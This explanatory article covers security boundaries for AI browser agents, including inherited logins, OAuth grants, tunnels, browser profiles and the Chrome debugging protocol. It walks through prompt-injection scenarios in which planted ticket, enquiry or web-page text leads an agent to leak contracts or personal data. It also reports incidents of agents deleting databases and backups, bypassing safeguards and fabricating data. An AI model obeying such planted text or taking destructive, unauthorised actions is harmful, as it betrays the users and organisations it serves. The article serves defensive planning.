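# Security boundaries for AI agents that use shared browsers, network tunnels and stored credentials

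## What a workplace AI agent can reach, and why older boundaries do not stop it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can take actions (open a web page, query a database, send a message) as well as write text. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's main parts as a model that plans and picks the next step, a memory, and tools, some of which only fetch information while others change things.

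Companies now give such agents office work, where they encounter data boundaries. A data boundary is a line that an organisation does not want certain data or authority to cross, such as the line between two customers' records or between the public internet and the payroll system. Most of these boundaries rely on controls that predate agents and check which website, machine or user account a request comes from. An agent working for an employee usually sends its requests from that employee's browser, machine and account, so the controls let them through.

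### One support ticket

A support worker might ask a browser agent, meaning one that reads and operates web pages, to summarise a customer's ticket on a support website and draft a reply. The agent works in the Chrome window that the worker already has open. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the agent takes in the page as a screenshot or a text outline of its elements, chooses an action such as a click, takes in the result and chooses again. Nobody has to type a password, because the worker logged in that morning and the site still accepts requests from that browser without a new login, a state known as a logged-in session. Session inheritance means that an agent acts with the logins already present in the browser it drives.

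The customer complains about an invoice. The company stores its invoices in a database on its private network, which outside machines cannot connect to. Its engineers have put an MCP server in front of the database so that a cloud-hosted agent can query it. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. The engineers have also set up a tunnel, a connection that a machine inside the network opens to the outside and that can then carry requests inward. The agent requests this customer's invoices and receives the rows.

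Before it finishes, the agent adds a line to a memory file, which holds notes or instructions that it loads in later sessions. The line might record that this customer pays in euros and name the customer's finance contact. The agent will load that line tomorrow while it works on another ticket, possibly for a colleague who shares the same agent.

By this point, one model has processed a stranger's text, rows from a private database and a note for future use. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the interaction history, the record of instructions, observations and responses that the agent consults at each step. This history still contains whatever the agent read on one site when it types into the next.

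### The products in December 2026

Most of the well-known browser agents now work inside an ordinary browser. OpenAI released a separate browser, Atlas, in October 2025 but announced its closure on July 9, 2026, as MacRumors' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas Browser Is Shutting Down* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set August 9 as the day Atlas would stop working and pointed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. The extension's store listing, OpenAI's *ChatGPT*, shows 11 million users and compatibility with Edge, Brave and Opera. Since October 15 the extension can operate a user's open tabs in its "Work" mode, while "Chat" mode only reads them, according to Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*. ChatGPT also has a cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer and could not log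 in to websites until OpenAI added a sign-in form on August 25, as Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* reported. Anthropic offers an extension on all its paid plans, and the Claude desktop app has a browser built in. The extension works only in Chrome, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*. Google is gradually releasing "auto browse" for Gemini in Chrome. Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot* describes a similar feature in Edge that is reaching Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers in the US first. Perplexity's Comet is still a whole browser with an agent built in, and Perplexity says it acts in authenticated sessions for email, banking and enterprise applications, according to The Decoder.

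### Three ways to act without a password

A website handles each request separately, so it needs a way to recognise a worker who has already logged in. At login, it gives the browser a session cookie, typically a long random string, which the browser attaches to every later request to the site. The server uses the string to find the worker's account. Until the cookie expires or the site cancels it, it is enough to use the account without entering the password or the code from the worker's phone again. This is why OpenAI, while winding down Atlas, told workplace administrators to remind users that cookie and session files are sensitive data.

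An agent can use the session cookie without reading it, because the browser attaches the cookie to the agent's clicks just as it would to a human's. Microsoft says that Copilot in Edge is signed in to any site it is allowed to use where the user is already signed in. Hiding the password from the model, as several products do, protects the password but doesn't stop the agent from using the signed-in session.

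Programs that communicate without a browser often use a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it. In the example, the MCP server might send one with each database query. The database service checks that the token is valid and that the query falls within the token's scope, meaning the operations and data it permits. The service does not check who sent the query, so somebody who copies the token from a log could send the same query and get the same rows.

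An OAuth grant is a user's recorded permission for an application to act on an account. Say the worker wants a scheduling application to read a work calendar. The application sends the worker to the calendar provider's consent page, which lists the requested scope. The worker clicks "approve", the provider records the grant, and the application receives tokens without learning the password. It can keep using the account after the worker closes the browser, for as long as its tokens last or it can renew them. A browser agent can also give this permission by clicking "approve".

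### What the older boundaries check

Browser makers built the same-origin policy to stop hostile scripts on one website from reading or changing pages from another. Without it, any web page could read the webmail open in another tab. An origin is the combination of scheme, host name and port in a page's address, so the "http" and "https" versions of an address are different origins, as are the versions with and without "www". When a script asks for data, the browser compares the script's origin with the data's and refuses access if they differ.

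The same-origin policy restricts scripts and has never covered people. A worker who copies an invoice number from one site to another moves data between origins, and browser makers treat that as the worker's decision. A browser agent also moves data by reading one page and typing into another, so no script breaks the policy. Wang and colleagues argue that this is a gap, because the transfer is automated and nobody may have approved it. When they tested five browsers with such agents, data crossed between origins both with and without an attack.

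Applying the old rule to agents would not necessarily solve the problem, and Zverev and colleagues raise two objections. First, many legitimate tasks need data to cross between origins, as when a user wants laptop specifications from several shops collected in a note-taking application. Second, a leak can happen within a single origin, as when an agent copies confidential account details into a public comment on the same site. A support portal that holds both private tickets and a public forum has this weakness. The objections seem right, and they mean that a page's origin is too coarse a basis for deciding whether to allow a transfer.

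Firewalls filter network connections, mainly by address, port and direction, and network engineers use them above all to block connections from outside. A browser agent on the worker's laptop is already inside the network. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, the documentation for using its Codex agent in Chrome, lists "internal tools" beside Gmail and Salesforce as sites the extension is for, and OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* suggests having ChatGPT read an internal dashboard. What the agent reads goes to the model's provider as part of the task, and OpenAI stores page text and screenshots once they become part of the agent's context. To the firewall, this transfer is ordinary outbound web traffic. A tunnel gets past the firewall in much the same way, because the machine that opens it is inside the network and connects outward.

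The operating system's file permissions set which user accounts may read or change each file. They are meant to keep users out of each other's files and ordinary users out of the system's. But a program normally runs under the account of the person who started it, so unless something else confines it, an agent with access to the worker's disk can open any file the worker can, including a settings file with keys in it. Permissions on the agent's memory files control who may open or edit them, but don't record whose words the agent copied into them.

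An agent with the worker's own rights therefore passes all three controls, even though they still restrict hostile scripts and outside machines as much as before. The controls assume that a request from the right browser, machine and account reflects a decision by the right person, and that assumption no longer holds. This also affects later audits. United Nations University's *Perplexity Comet* warns that auditors will attribute the agent's actions to the human user.

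Agent makers add their own limits. Copilot in Edge cannot use saved passwords or autofill data, and Codex requires confirmation before it uses each new website. But the agent product enforces these limits, and the underlying permissions are much broader. When a user installs the Codex extension, Chrome may prompt the user to let it "read and change all your data on all websites", and Codex's own confirmations and blocklists then narrow that access. An administrator assessing such a set-up is therefore assessing the agent maker's software as much as the browser.

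### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Suppose a sentence below the ticket's complaint about the invoice tells any AI that reads it to fetch another customer's invoices and include them in the reply. If the agent complies, that is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly follows text in the material it reads as an instruction.

Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the user's text as a parameter, which the database engine cannot execute. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no equivalent defence. The model receives the worker's request and the customer's ticket as one sequence of tokens, the small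 units of text it processes, and only predicts the next token. Training the model to favour the worker's words and marking the ticket as data both make a successful attack less likely, but neither creates a boundary.

The post instead recommends the older idea of a confused deputy, a program with legitimate rights that someone without those rights induces to misuse them. Here, the customer cannot query the invoice database but can write to the agent, which has access to it. Developers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to plan for the risk that remains. To gauge the possible damage, he assumes the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call.

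That is pessimistic as a forecast, since many injections fail, but existing research supports it as a basis for planning. In August 2025 the security team at Brave, a rival browser maker, examined what happened when a user asked Comet to summarise a web page, which is nearly the task in the example. Willison (2025), in *Agentic Browser Security*, quotes their finding that Comet fed part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's instructions, so a prepared page could give an attacker access to the user's emails. Perplexity had also hired Trail of Bits to test Comet before launch. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports four injection techniques that could extract private information from Gmail through the browser's assistant.

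A confused deputy can also hand over lasting authority. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes tests in which the user sets a read-only task, planted page text leads the agent to an OAuth-style consent page on a second site, and the agent approves access that the user never mentioned in the task. An attacker who gains access this way can then use the tokens without the agent.

### Three causes of a crossed boundary

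An outsider may mislead the agent. Zverev and colleagues count three ways for hostile content to reach a browser agent: the attacker runs a whole website, posts text on a trusted site as one of its users, or controls a third-party frame such as an advertisement. A support ticket is posted text, and few companies could refuse it, because the agent's job is to read what strangers write. The hostile text need not contain an instruction. Kim and colleagues list "malicious data injection" separately, and their examples include attacker-supplied values for financial parameters. A false bank account number in a ticket would do harm even if the agent ignored every embedded command.

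The agent may also overstep its task unprompted. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that Gemini might click the wrong button or order something without permission. Wang and colleagues describe how an ordinary request can also move data between sites. A page embeds a second site in a frame, and the user asks the agent to write a summary of the page in a text box. The agent summarises everything visible, so the second site's data ends up in the first. A support worker would have the same problem if the ticket page contained a billing panel with a customer-facing reply box below it. Because no attacker is involved, a filter that looks for malicious instructions would not catch the leak.

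One user or agent can also leave behind state that another picks up, such as logins, notes, open tabs or anything else that outlasts the task. According to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, anything a user signs in to in that browser stays available to Claude in later sessions on the same computer. Voorhees (2026), in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, signed in to two sites from an iPhone and found that ChatGPT's cloud browser was still logged in when he switched to his Mac. This is convenient for one person with one set of accounts, but it becomes a boundary failure when the next task has no legitimate need for that login or the next user is someone else.

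Real incidents can combine these causes, and memory files make that easy. Kim and colleagues class memory poisoning, the planting of false or malicious entries in an agent's memory, as an attack by someone who already has access to the agent's internals, and consider it less practical than attacks from outside. That is less reassuring when an agent writes its own notes from customers' tickets, because the agent can save a sentence a customer wrote and, a week later, load it for a different worker as one of its own instructions.

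## List what the agent can read, change and send

Before choosing protections, an administrator needs to know what the agent could do if it followed the wrong instruction. A reach table records this in four columns: the sources an outsider can write to, the private data the agent can read, the channels by which data can leave, and the changes that nobody can undo.

The first three columns come from software developer Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The trifecta is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, a prompt injection can make it fetch private data and send it to the attacker. This kind of theft fails if any of the three is missing.

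Willison lists more than a dozen products in which people had demonstrated the attack by June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outgoing channel. Listing channels separately is therefore useful, since an administrator can often close one without having to make the model harder to fool. But vendors can't make this fix for users who combine tools from different suppliers, as MCP encourages them to. A single tool can also supply all three parts. The MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, could read public comments from anyone, read private code, and publish what it had read.

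Willison advises avoiding the combination entirely. He distrusts filters that vendors advertise as catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker can word an instruction in endless ways. His advice is hard to follow with a browser agent, since an ordinary logged-in browser can open strangers' pages, read private accounts and send requests almost anywhere. An employer that wants such an agent will probably have to accept some of all three abilities, so it helps to know how much of each the agent has.

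The trifecta covers only data theft. An outsider doesn't need an outgoing channel to make an agent delete a customer list, and the agent could also delete it by mistake. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* finds a similar gap in Microsoft's list of ways agents fail, where all seven of the 2026 additions assume an attacker. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software security risks, includes some failures without an attacker in its 2026 list for agents. Mistakes can also leak data. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its settings file, read all the computer's environment variables instead and exposed live passwords. The fourth column covers the destructive cases. For accidental leaks, the second and third columns matter even when the first is empty.

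### A worked example

Suppose a sales employee runs a browser agent in the browser they use every day. The employee is logged in to work email, a calendar, a shared drive, the company chat, an HR portal and a customer relationship management (CRM) system, where the sales team records customers and deals. They are also still logged in to a personal bank account. For each site, the administrator records in the table who outside the company can put text there, what private data the site holds, how data could leave through it, and what the agent could irreversibly change.

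| Outsiders can write to | Private data the agent can read | Data can leave through | Changes nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | Work mailbox | Email the agent sends | Sending a customer a binding quote |
| Calendar invitations | Customer records in the CRM | Calendar invitations to outsiders | Permanently deleting CRM records |
| Enquiries that the company's website files in the CRM | Contracts and price lists on the shared drive | Forms and comment boxes on websites | Overwriting files that have no backup |
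| Public web pages | Company chat | Shared-drive links opened to outsiders | Buying non-refundable goods or travel |
| | Pay and personal details in the HR portal | Web addresses the agent opens | |
| | Statements in the employee's bank account | | |

The entries in a row are unrelated. Any source can combine with any private store and any channel, so there are 4 × 6 × 5 = 120 combinations. Email appears in three columns because strangers can write to the mailbox, the mailbox holds private messages, and the agent can send from it. The table assumes that outsiders can't post in the company chat or add files to the shared drive. If customers had guest access to both, there would be six sources and 180 combinations.

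One of the 120 combinations runs from a website enquiry through the shared drive to an email. An outsider fills in the company's public enquiry form, and the website saves the text in the CRM as a possible sale. The next morning, the employee asks the agent to answer the new enquiries. The outsider's enquiry contains a passage addressed to the agent, asking it to include the terms that a named competitor receives. The agent opens the shared drive, where the employee is already logged in, finds the competitor's contract, copies the discount into its reply and emails the reply to the address on the form. If the agent had needed approval to send the email, the employee might have caught the mistake, but only by reading the draft closely enough to notice whose discount it contained.

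An agent that can read private data and open web pages can also leak that data without sending a message. Suppose an employee asks the agent to research a company before a sales call, and the agent opens the company's website. A page there contains instructions for AI assistants to look up their user's personal details before continuing. The agent opens the HR portal and reads the employee's home address and salary. It then follows the page's instructions to open another page whose URL includes those details. Web servers commonly log requested URLs, so the site's owner can read the details in the log. The agent might still write a good research summary, so the employee may not notice the leak. Requiring approval before the agent sends email or submits a form would not prevent this, because the agent only opens pages. Willison mentions related channels that are easy to overlook, such as loading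 an image or giving the user a link to click.

### What the count can and cannot tell

An administrator can use the count to compare set-ups. An agent with two sources, three stores and two channels has 12 combinations, so if it can do the job, the administrator should start with it rather than the sales employee's browser. The count also helps show which restriction would remove the most combinations. In the example, removing one source eliminates 30, removing one channel 24 and removing one private store 20. Emptying any of the three columns brings the count to zero. The administrator can count again once protections are in place.

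But an agent with 120 combinations is not ten times as likely to leak data as one with 12, because the combinations are not independent. If the model ignores instructions on web pages, all 30 combinations that start from a web page become less likely. If it obeys one such instruction, the attacker may get data from several stores at once. The combinations also differ in likelihood and harm, so one route from incoming email to a payroll database might matter more than all 120 in the example.

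The number also depends on how detailed the administrator makes the table. Listing contracts and price lists as two stores would raise it to 140 without giving the agent any new access. Comparisons therefore make sense only between tables with the same level of detail, and it helps to mark the most sensitive store in each.

The multiplication does not include the fourth column. An outsider who wants to cause damage needs only a source and a change, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs in the example. A mistake can cause damage through a change alone.

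### How often employees give agents access

Dashlane, which sells password management, surveyed 800 IT and security leaders and 3,000 knowledge workers in the US, the UK and France. Dashlane's *Misplaced Trust* concludes that employees are giving agents access to their work accounts and that many IT and security teams don't know about it. The company defines an agent's credential as any login, token or session that the agent uses on an employee's behalf, so a session inherited from the employee counts even if the employee never shares a password. According to Dashlane's *AI has the keys, and organizations are paying the price* (2026), 72% of businesses had a security incident related to agents' credentials or access in the past year.

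That figure could be too low, because it presumably rests on the leaders' answers, and leaders who don't know which agents have logins will also miss some of the incidents. It could also be too high, because "incident" is a vague word and a company that sells credential security has an interest in a high number. Other vendors' figures differ. ServiceNow, a business software company, found that 88% of UK firms had had an "agentic security incident" in a year (Kelly, 2026, *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident"*). The two figures cover different countries and may use different definitions, so neither is a reliable estimate of how often a typical company has a serious incident.

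Okta, which sells identity software, reports in *AI Agents at Work 2026* that 16% of employees share login credentials and passwords with AI tools, including chatbots and writing assistants as well as agents. Employees also connect these tools to email, cloud storage and CRM databases.

Nudge Security, another vendor, used records from its customers' systems instead of relying on people's memories. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, reports that 74% of these organisations had at least one Anthropic integration and 67% had one from OpenAI. Among those with at least one agent, the median organisation had seven. Many of the agents used the OAuth grant or key of the employee who set them up. Nudge's customers are not a random sample, and an integration is not necessarily an agent. Still, the surveys and the records both suggest that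 administrators should expect to find agents with employee access and not wait for someone to report them.

### Damage without an attacker

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) is the largest collection of agent failures without an attacker. It comes from Cyera, which sells data security software, including a product for controlling agents. The company gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, from sources including the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, the security press and discussion threads about failures in live systems. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, select the relevant ones and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system directly harmed an organisation without an outside attacker.

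Deletion is the largest group in their breakdown, with 65 incidents. Coding agents that could act without confirmation caused most of them. In one, an agent erased a software company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The researchers also count 59 incidents of poor access control or bypassed safeguards, 30 service or physical disruptions, 23 cases of silently corrupted or fabricated data, 22 exposures of data or secrets, and 19 financial losses. These groups total 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Elsewhere, the study gives 18 data exposures instead of 22. The breakdown is therefore more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as a precise measure of proportions.

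Public reports are also a skewed sample. People notice a missing database at once and often complain about it online, while a leaked key may go unnoticed. Halamish and Tokarev say that exposed data and poor access control are probably heavily under-reported, so the 65 deletions and 22 exposures don't show that deletion is three times as common as exposure. Many of the examples come from a public forum where programmers report problems with Claude Code, and some of the disruptions involve robotaxis. The collection is therefore a poor guide to how often a sales employee's browser agent would fail.

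The study also doesn't measure a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without harm. Cyera found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which it links to the spread of coding agents. More use would produce more failures even if each agent had become more reliable. StackGen, which sells software for running computer systems, searched almost 180,000 public records and found at least nine documented cases since last year in which agents wiped data or destroyed live systems, according to Channel Dive. The gap between StackGen's nine cases and Cyera's 65 is probably due largely to what each company counted and over what period. Even nine cases justify the fourth column, because one deletion without a backup can destroy a company's records.

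### What inventories miss

It is better to fill in the table by going through the browser, the accounts and the machine with the employee than to start from an official list of approved AI tools. *IA générative en entreprise* (Loupia, 2026) reports on a survey by the security company WatchGuard of 684 employees at small and medium-sized firms, in which 64% used AI tools their management had not approved. Fewer than 30% of the organisations kept an inventory of such tools. A written policy does not solve this. *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles ?* (Belfiore, 2026) reports on a survey by the identity security company Delinea, in which 99.7% of IT managers said their company had a formal policy on what data AI may access, but only 36% could always trace who had authorised access to sensitive data.

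Browser extensions are easy to leave off the list. An extension with permission to read and change every page can add text to what the agent reads and send the page's contents to the extension's maker, so it belongs among both the sources and the channels. Rojas (2026) reports in *Office laptops run more than ten browser add-ons at once* that 53% of extensions in companies can access passwords and cookies, and 52% of workers have more than ten extensions installed. Akamai, which sells network security, also warns that attackers target browser and coding add-ons to steal keys.

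Synchronisation can add items to the table without anyone touching the work laptop. A browser profile stores one user's browser data, including cookies, saved logins, extensions and history. If the employee signs in to the same browser account at home, the browser may copy saved passwords and extensions between the two computers. A shopping extension installed at home could then read the CRM on the work laptop. The administrator should check which account the browser syncs with and what it copies.

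Old OAuth grants don't appear in the browser's tabs. Markovic notes that they last until someone revokes them, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool, and that the data moves directly between cloud services without crossing the company's network. An agent that a sales manager built inside the CRM may also keep its access when the manager changes jobs within the company. Each account's list of connected applications usually shows these grants, so the administrator needs to check that list for every account in the table.

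Finally, some programs on the employee's machine may accept connections only from that machine. Developers often leave test databases and control panels without a password for this reason, but an agent running on the same machine may be able to open them. The administrator can have the operating system list every program that is accepting connections, then enter those the agent can open in the table under private data and, if they take commands, under irreversible changes as well. Key files on the machine belong in the table too. *93% of Organizations Use or Plan to Use AI Agents* (Alger, 2026) describes a survey in which 92% of respondents reported AI on at least some local machines, with the ability to access encryption keys and SSH keys, which are used to log in to servers.

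## Decide which browser profile the agent uses

The sales employee's browser gave the agent 120 combinations of source, private store and channel, largely because the employee was logged in to everything. The administrator could instead give the agent its own browser profile and log it in only to the CRM. Outsiders could then reach the agent through two sources, website enquiries and public web pages. The agent could read one private store, the CRM, and data could leave through two channels, web forms and the addresses the agent opens. That makes 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 combinations, assuming the CRM can't send email. The employee would have to send the agent's replies, and the agent could still permanently delete CRM records.

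The count stays this low only if the CRM login opens nothing else. Many companies use single sign-on, where one login opens many applications, so an agent with that session may be able to open the HR portal without another password. The administrator can check by opening each sensitive site in the agent's profile and seeing whether a login page appears.

A separate profile is one of five common arrangements. Another is an isolated browser context, which has its own cookies and storage inside one running browser, much like a private window.

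| Arrangement | What the agent shares | What survives a task | Cost in convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's live browser | All the user's logins, tabs, site data and extensions | Everything, including the agent's changes | Very little set-up, but the user should stay and watch |
| A separate profile on the same machine | The machine, its files and its network | The profile's own logins and site data | One new login per site |
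| An isolated context in a shared browser | The running browser and its control connection | Nothing in the context once it closes | A new login each time, unless a tool loads a saved one |
| A fresh temporary browser | The machine, its files and its network | Downloads and changes on websites | A slower start and a new login each time |
| A browser hosted by a provider | The provider's computer, and often one set of logins for all the user's devices | Logins, until they expire or the user clears them | Some sites block it or demand extra checks |

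### What people give up by leaving the live browser

Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect* makes the case for letting an agent use the live browser. Internal dashboards often sit behind single sign-on or a virtual private network, and an agent that tries to sign in often fails. A developer may also have spent ten minutes reproducing an error and want the agent to take over on the same page. However, the agent then gets access to all data in the profile, including open tabs, cookies and anything sites have stored there.

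The browsers built into the Claude and ChatGPT desktop apps keep their own cookies and logins, so they work like a separate profile. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*, recommends the built-in browser for web tasks that the user hands over entirely, such as collecting a month's invoices from a vendor's portal, and the user's own Chrome for work on a page that is already open. OpenAI gives similar advice in *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, but ChatGPT may suggest Chrome when the ChatGPT extension can use an existing login there. If an employee accepts that suggestion, the agent is back in the live profile.

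Importing cookies saves the employee from signing in again, but it partly weakens the separation between the agent's browser profile and the employee's own. Claude's users can copy cookies from their everyday browser site by site. According to the August announcement, banking, email and single sign-on sites are left out unless the user includes them. Anthropic's help page says that every site starts out selected, with the sensitive ones labelled and listed first. Administrators should plan for the second, riskier default. Import is on by default for most Team and Enterprise customers. Turning it off doesn't remove cookies already imported, which, according to Anthropic, stay until they expire or the user clears them.

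OpenClaw, an agent program that people run on their own machines, offers two compromises, both described in its *v2026.8.1*. A Chrome extension lets the user share only the tabs they choose with the agent. A shared tab is still logged in, so the agent can act in that account. On a Mac, the user can instead copy cookies into a separate browser. If that browser runs on another machine, the user can copy cookies only for sites on a list they have approved. Some logins won't work after copying, because a site may keep part of its login data outside the cookies or tie the session to one device.

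A hosted browser also separates the agent from the employee's computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says the cloud browser uses none of the tabs, saved passwords or logins on the user's device, and can keep working after the user closes the computer. Users can delete its stored data for one site or all sites in ChatGPT's settings. But the day after OpenAI added logins, Voorhees couldn't get the feature to work from Safari on a Mac, and on an iPhone had to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out, by hand. A hosted browser is also outside the company's network, so it can't open internal dashboards unless the company makes them reachable, a restriction some employers will want.

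### The Chrome DevTools Protocol gives access to the whole browser

Most tools that connect an agent to Chrome use the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), an interface that Google built for debugging web pages. The browser automation tools Playwright and Puppeteer send their commands over it. So does Google's MCP server, which reached version 1.0 in May 2026 under the name Chrome DevTools for agents (Google, *Streamline your AI coding workflow with Chrome DevTools for agents 1.0*, 2026).

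When a developer starts Chrome with a remote debugging port, Chrome listens there for commands from other programs on the machine. The protocol has no authentication of its own, so a program can connect without a password or token, according to *When your user is an AI agent*, an unsigned essay by someone who worked on Google's server but does not speak for Google. The connection address contains a long random identifier, but Chrome gives it to any program that requests it on the same port.

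A program connected to the browser's debugging protocol can read every cookie, including those that websites hide from scripts on their own pages. It can also list and control all the tabs, read the data each site has stored and run code in any page. A debugger needs this much access, and the design made sense when the only user was a developer inspecting their own work. But an agent that connects to use one tab gets access to the whole browser. The tool between the agent and the protocol may limit the agent to a few narrow commands, but safety then depends on that tool.

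### What changed in Chrome 136 and Chrome 144

Attackers also use the debugging port to steal cookies. In 2024 Google introduced App-Bound Encryption, which makes it harder for other programs to take Chrome's cookies from the disk. Harris (2025), in *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security*, reports that account hijacking with cookies stolen this way fell substantially, and that attackers then turned increasingly to remote debugging.

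Since version 136, Chrome has therefore ignored the debugging switches when they apply to its default data directory, the folder that holds the user's normal profiles. Anyone who wants a debugging port has to specify a different folder, which does not contain the user's existing logins. Chrome encrypts the data in that folder with a different key.

The rule protects the everyday profile, but not the logins that build up in the new folder. If the agent's browser has an open debugging port, any program on the machine can connect to it and use the accounts the agent has signed in to. *Return of the Cookie Monster* (Gomez, 2026) also shows that an intruder already on the machine can still take control of a browser that the user started normally. Chrome for Testing, a version for automation, keeps the old behaviour, so it is a poor choice for real accounts.

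Chrome 144 added a supervised way to connect an agent to the user's everyday profile. The user first turns on remote debugging on a developer page in Chrome. When the agent's MCP server requests a connection, Chrome shows a dialog and the user clicks "Allow" or "Deny". During the session, Chrome shows a banner stating that automated test software is controlling it. According to Google's *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025), the dialog appears for every new connection to prevent misuse by malicious actors. The approval lapses when the tool disconnects or the browser restarts.

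These steps control when an agent connects to the browser, but not which pages it visits afterwards. A user who clicks "Allow" so that the agent can fix a misplaced button also gives it access to the email open in another tab.

Some users have asked for Chrome to remember their approval (issue 825 on the project's public tracker). The Chrome team answered that it knew of no simple way to do so without allowing "any program on the machine to easily access your data". The essay mentions three proposals (a checkbox, a launch setting and a stored token), none of which had shipped when it appeared. The repeated dialog is a nuisance, and some people will probably learn to click through it, but the team's objection seems sound because other programs on the machine could also exploit a stored approval.

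### Check the tool's default mode

Administrators who accept a default can give an agent the wrong browser profile. Chrome DevTools for agents starts a new Chrome instance with its own profile by default, according to Google's *Get started with Chrome DevTools for agents*. It can also use a temporary profile, connect to the live browser through the Chrome 144 dialog, or connect to a debugging port that the user has opened manually. Google suggests the manual port for agents that run inside a sandbox and can't use the dialog.

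Playwright's MCP server also uses a separate profile by default, which keeps cookies and logins between sessions. Playwright's *Profile & State* says each project folder gets its own profile, and only one browser can use a profile at a time. By default, Playwright's command-line tool instead loses its cookies when the browser closes. Someone who tests with the command-line tool and then deploys the MCP server could leave accounts signed in without meaning to.

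The MCP server's "isolated" mode starts each session fresh and writes nothing to disk. But a developer can have it load a file of saved login data, so that the session begins logged in. A third mode uses an extension to connect to the user's open tabs.

OpenClaw has a managed profile for the agent and a built-in option for connecting to the user's own profile. OpenClaw's *Multi-profile and existing-session attach* calls the user's profile riskier and says to use it only when the user is at the computer to approve the connection.

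### Is it like giving the agent a terminal?

People who build and use these tools disagree about whether an agent should ever connect to a live profile. *When your user is an AI agent* defends the practice for developers at their own machines, arguing that it adds little to the risks they already accept. A coding agent often has a terminal, so it can run programs as the developer and read the browser's cookie file. Developers also run strangers' installation scripts when they add software packages. The essay compares connecting the browser to sharing a screen with a colleague, which is reasonable if you trust them.

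Critics answer that trusting the agent is not enough, because a web page can mislead it. In xnx's thread *Let your Coding Agent debug the browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP*, on the programmers' forum Hacker News, aadishv described letting a coding agent search for albums in a YouTube Music tab, using an independent tool that also connects to the live browser. Etheryte replied that aadishv was "one prompt injection away" from giving someone access to everything. Another participant called opt-ins "security theater" when so much is at stake. aadishv mentioned watching with a finger on the escape key, but bergheim predicted that aadishv would stop watching once it started to feel safe.

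Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) treats every website a user visits as a separate trust zone, distinct from the agent's conversation, the model provider's servers and the open internet. An agent in a live profile connects these zones. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* reports an attack that used a misled agent in ChatGPT Atlas to steal data across sites.

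The terminal comparison has two weaknesses. Attackers switched to remote debugging after Chrome encrypted the cookies, which they would have had little reason to do if reading the cookie file were as good as a live connection. The comparison also assumes that the agent has a terminal. A support worker's browser agent may not have one, and then the logged-in browser accounts for most of the risk. Calling the Chrome dialog "security theater" is too harsh, because the dialog makes it harder for other programs to connect unnoticed. But it can't help after the user has approved the connection and the agent opens a hostile page.

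Both sides leave room for agreement. The essay limits the screen-sharing comparison to one person supervising one agent, and describes unattended fleets of agents as the least-solved case. In the thread, mh- recommends a dedicated Chrome profile that is logged in only to the site in use. Much of the remaining disagreement seems to depend on whose text the agent reads while it is connected. The risk is modest when a developer watches an agent repair the layout of the company's own page, but greater when an agent answers customers' tickets in the same browser, because it reads strangers' text all day.

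### Contexts separate cookies but are not a security boundary

Each browser context has its own cookies and local storage, so two contexts can be logged in to one site as different users. Contexts are attractive because they take less time and memory to open than new browsers. *Browser Session Isolation Issue*, a development team's analysis of a bug in its own chat product, estimates that a context opens in about 100 milliseconds, while a new browser takes two to three seconds and uses 100 to 300 megabytes of memory.

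But all contexts in a browser share one debugging connection, and any program connected to it can list the pages in every context and take control of them. *When your user is an AI agent*, an essay by someone who helped add contexts to Google's server, says the team added them for testing, such as debugging a chat application with two users at once. The team did not design contexts as a security boundary, and the essay says they don't act as one. For shared environments, it recommends a separate data directory and Chrome process for each session.

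A context therefore keeps a web page from accessing another context's cookies, but it doesn't restrict the program that controls the browser. If the agent can act only through a tool that confines it to one context, the separation is as reliable as that tool. An agent that can also run commands on the machine may be able to bypass the tool by connecting directly to the debugging port. It may also be able to open the files of other profiles under the same operating-system account, so separate profiles aren't enough either. With such an agent, sessions for different customers need separate system accounts or, better, separate machines.

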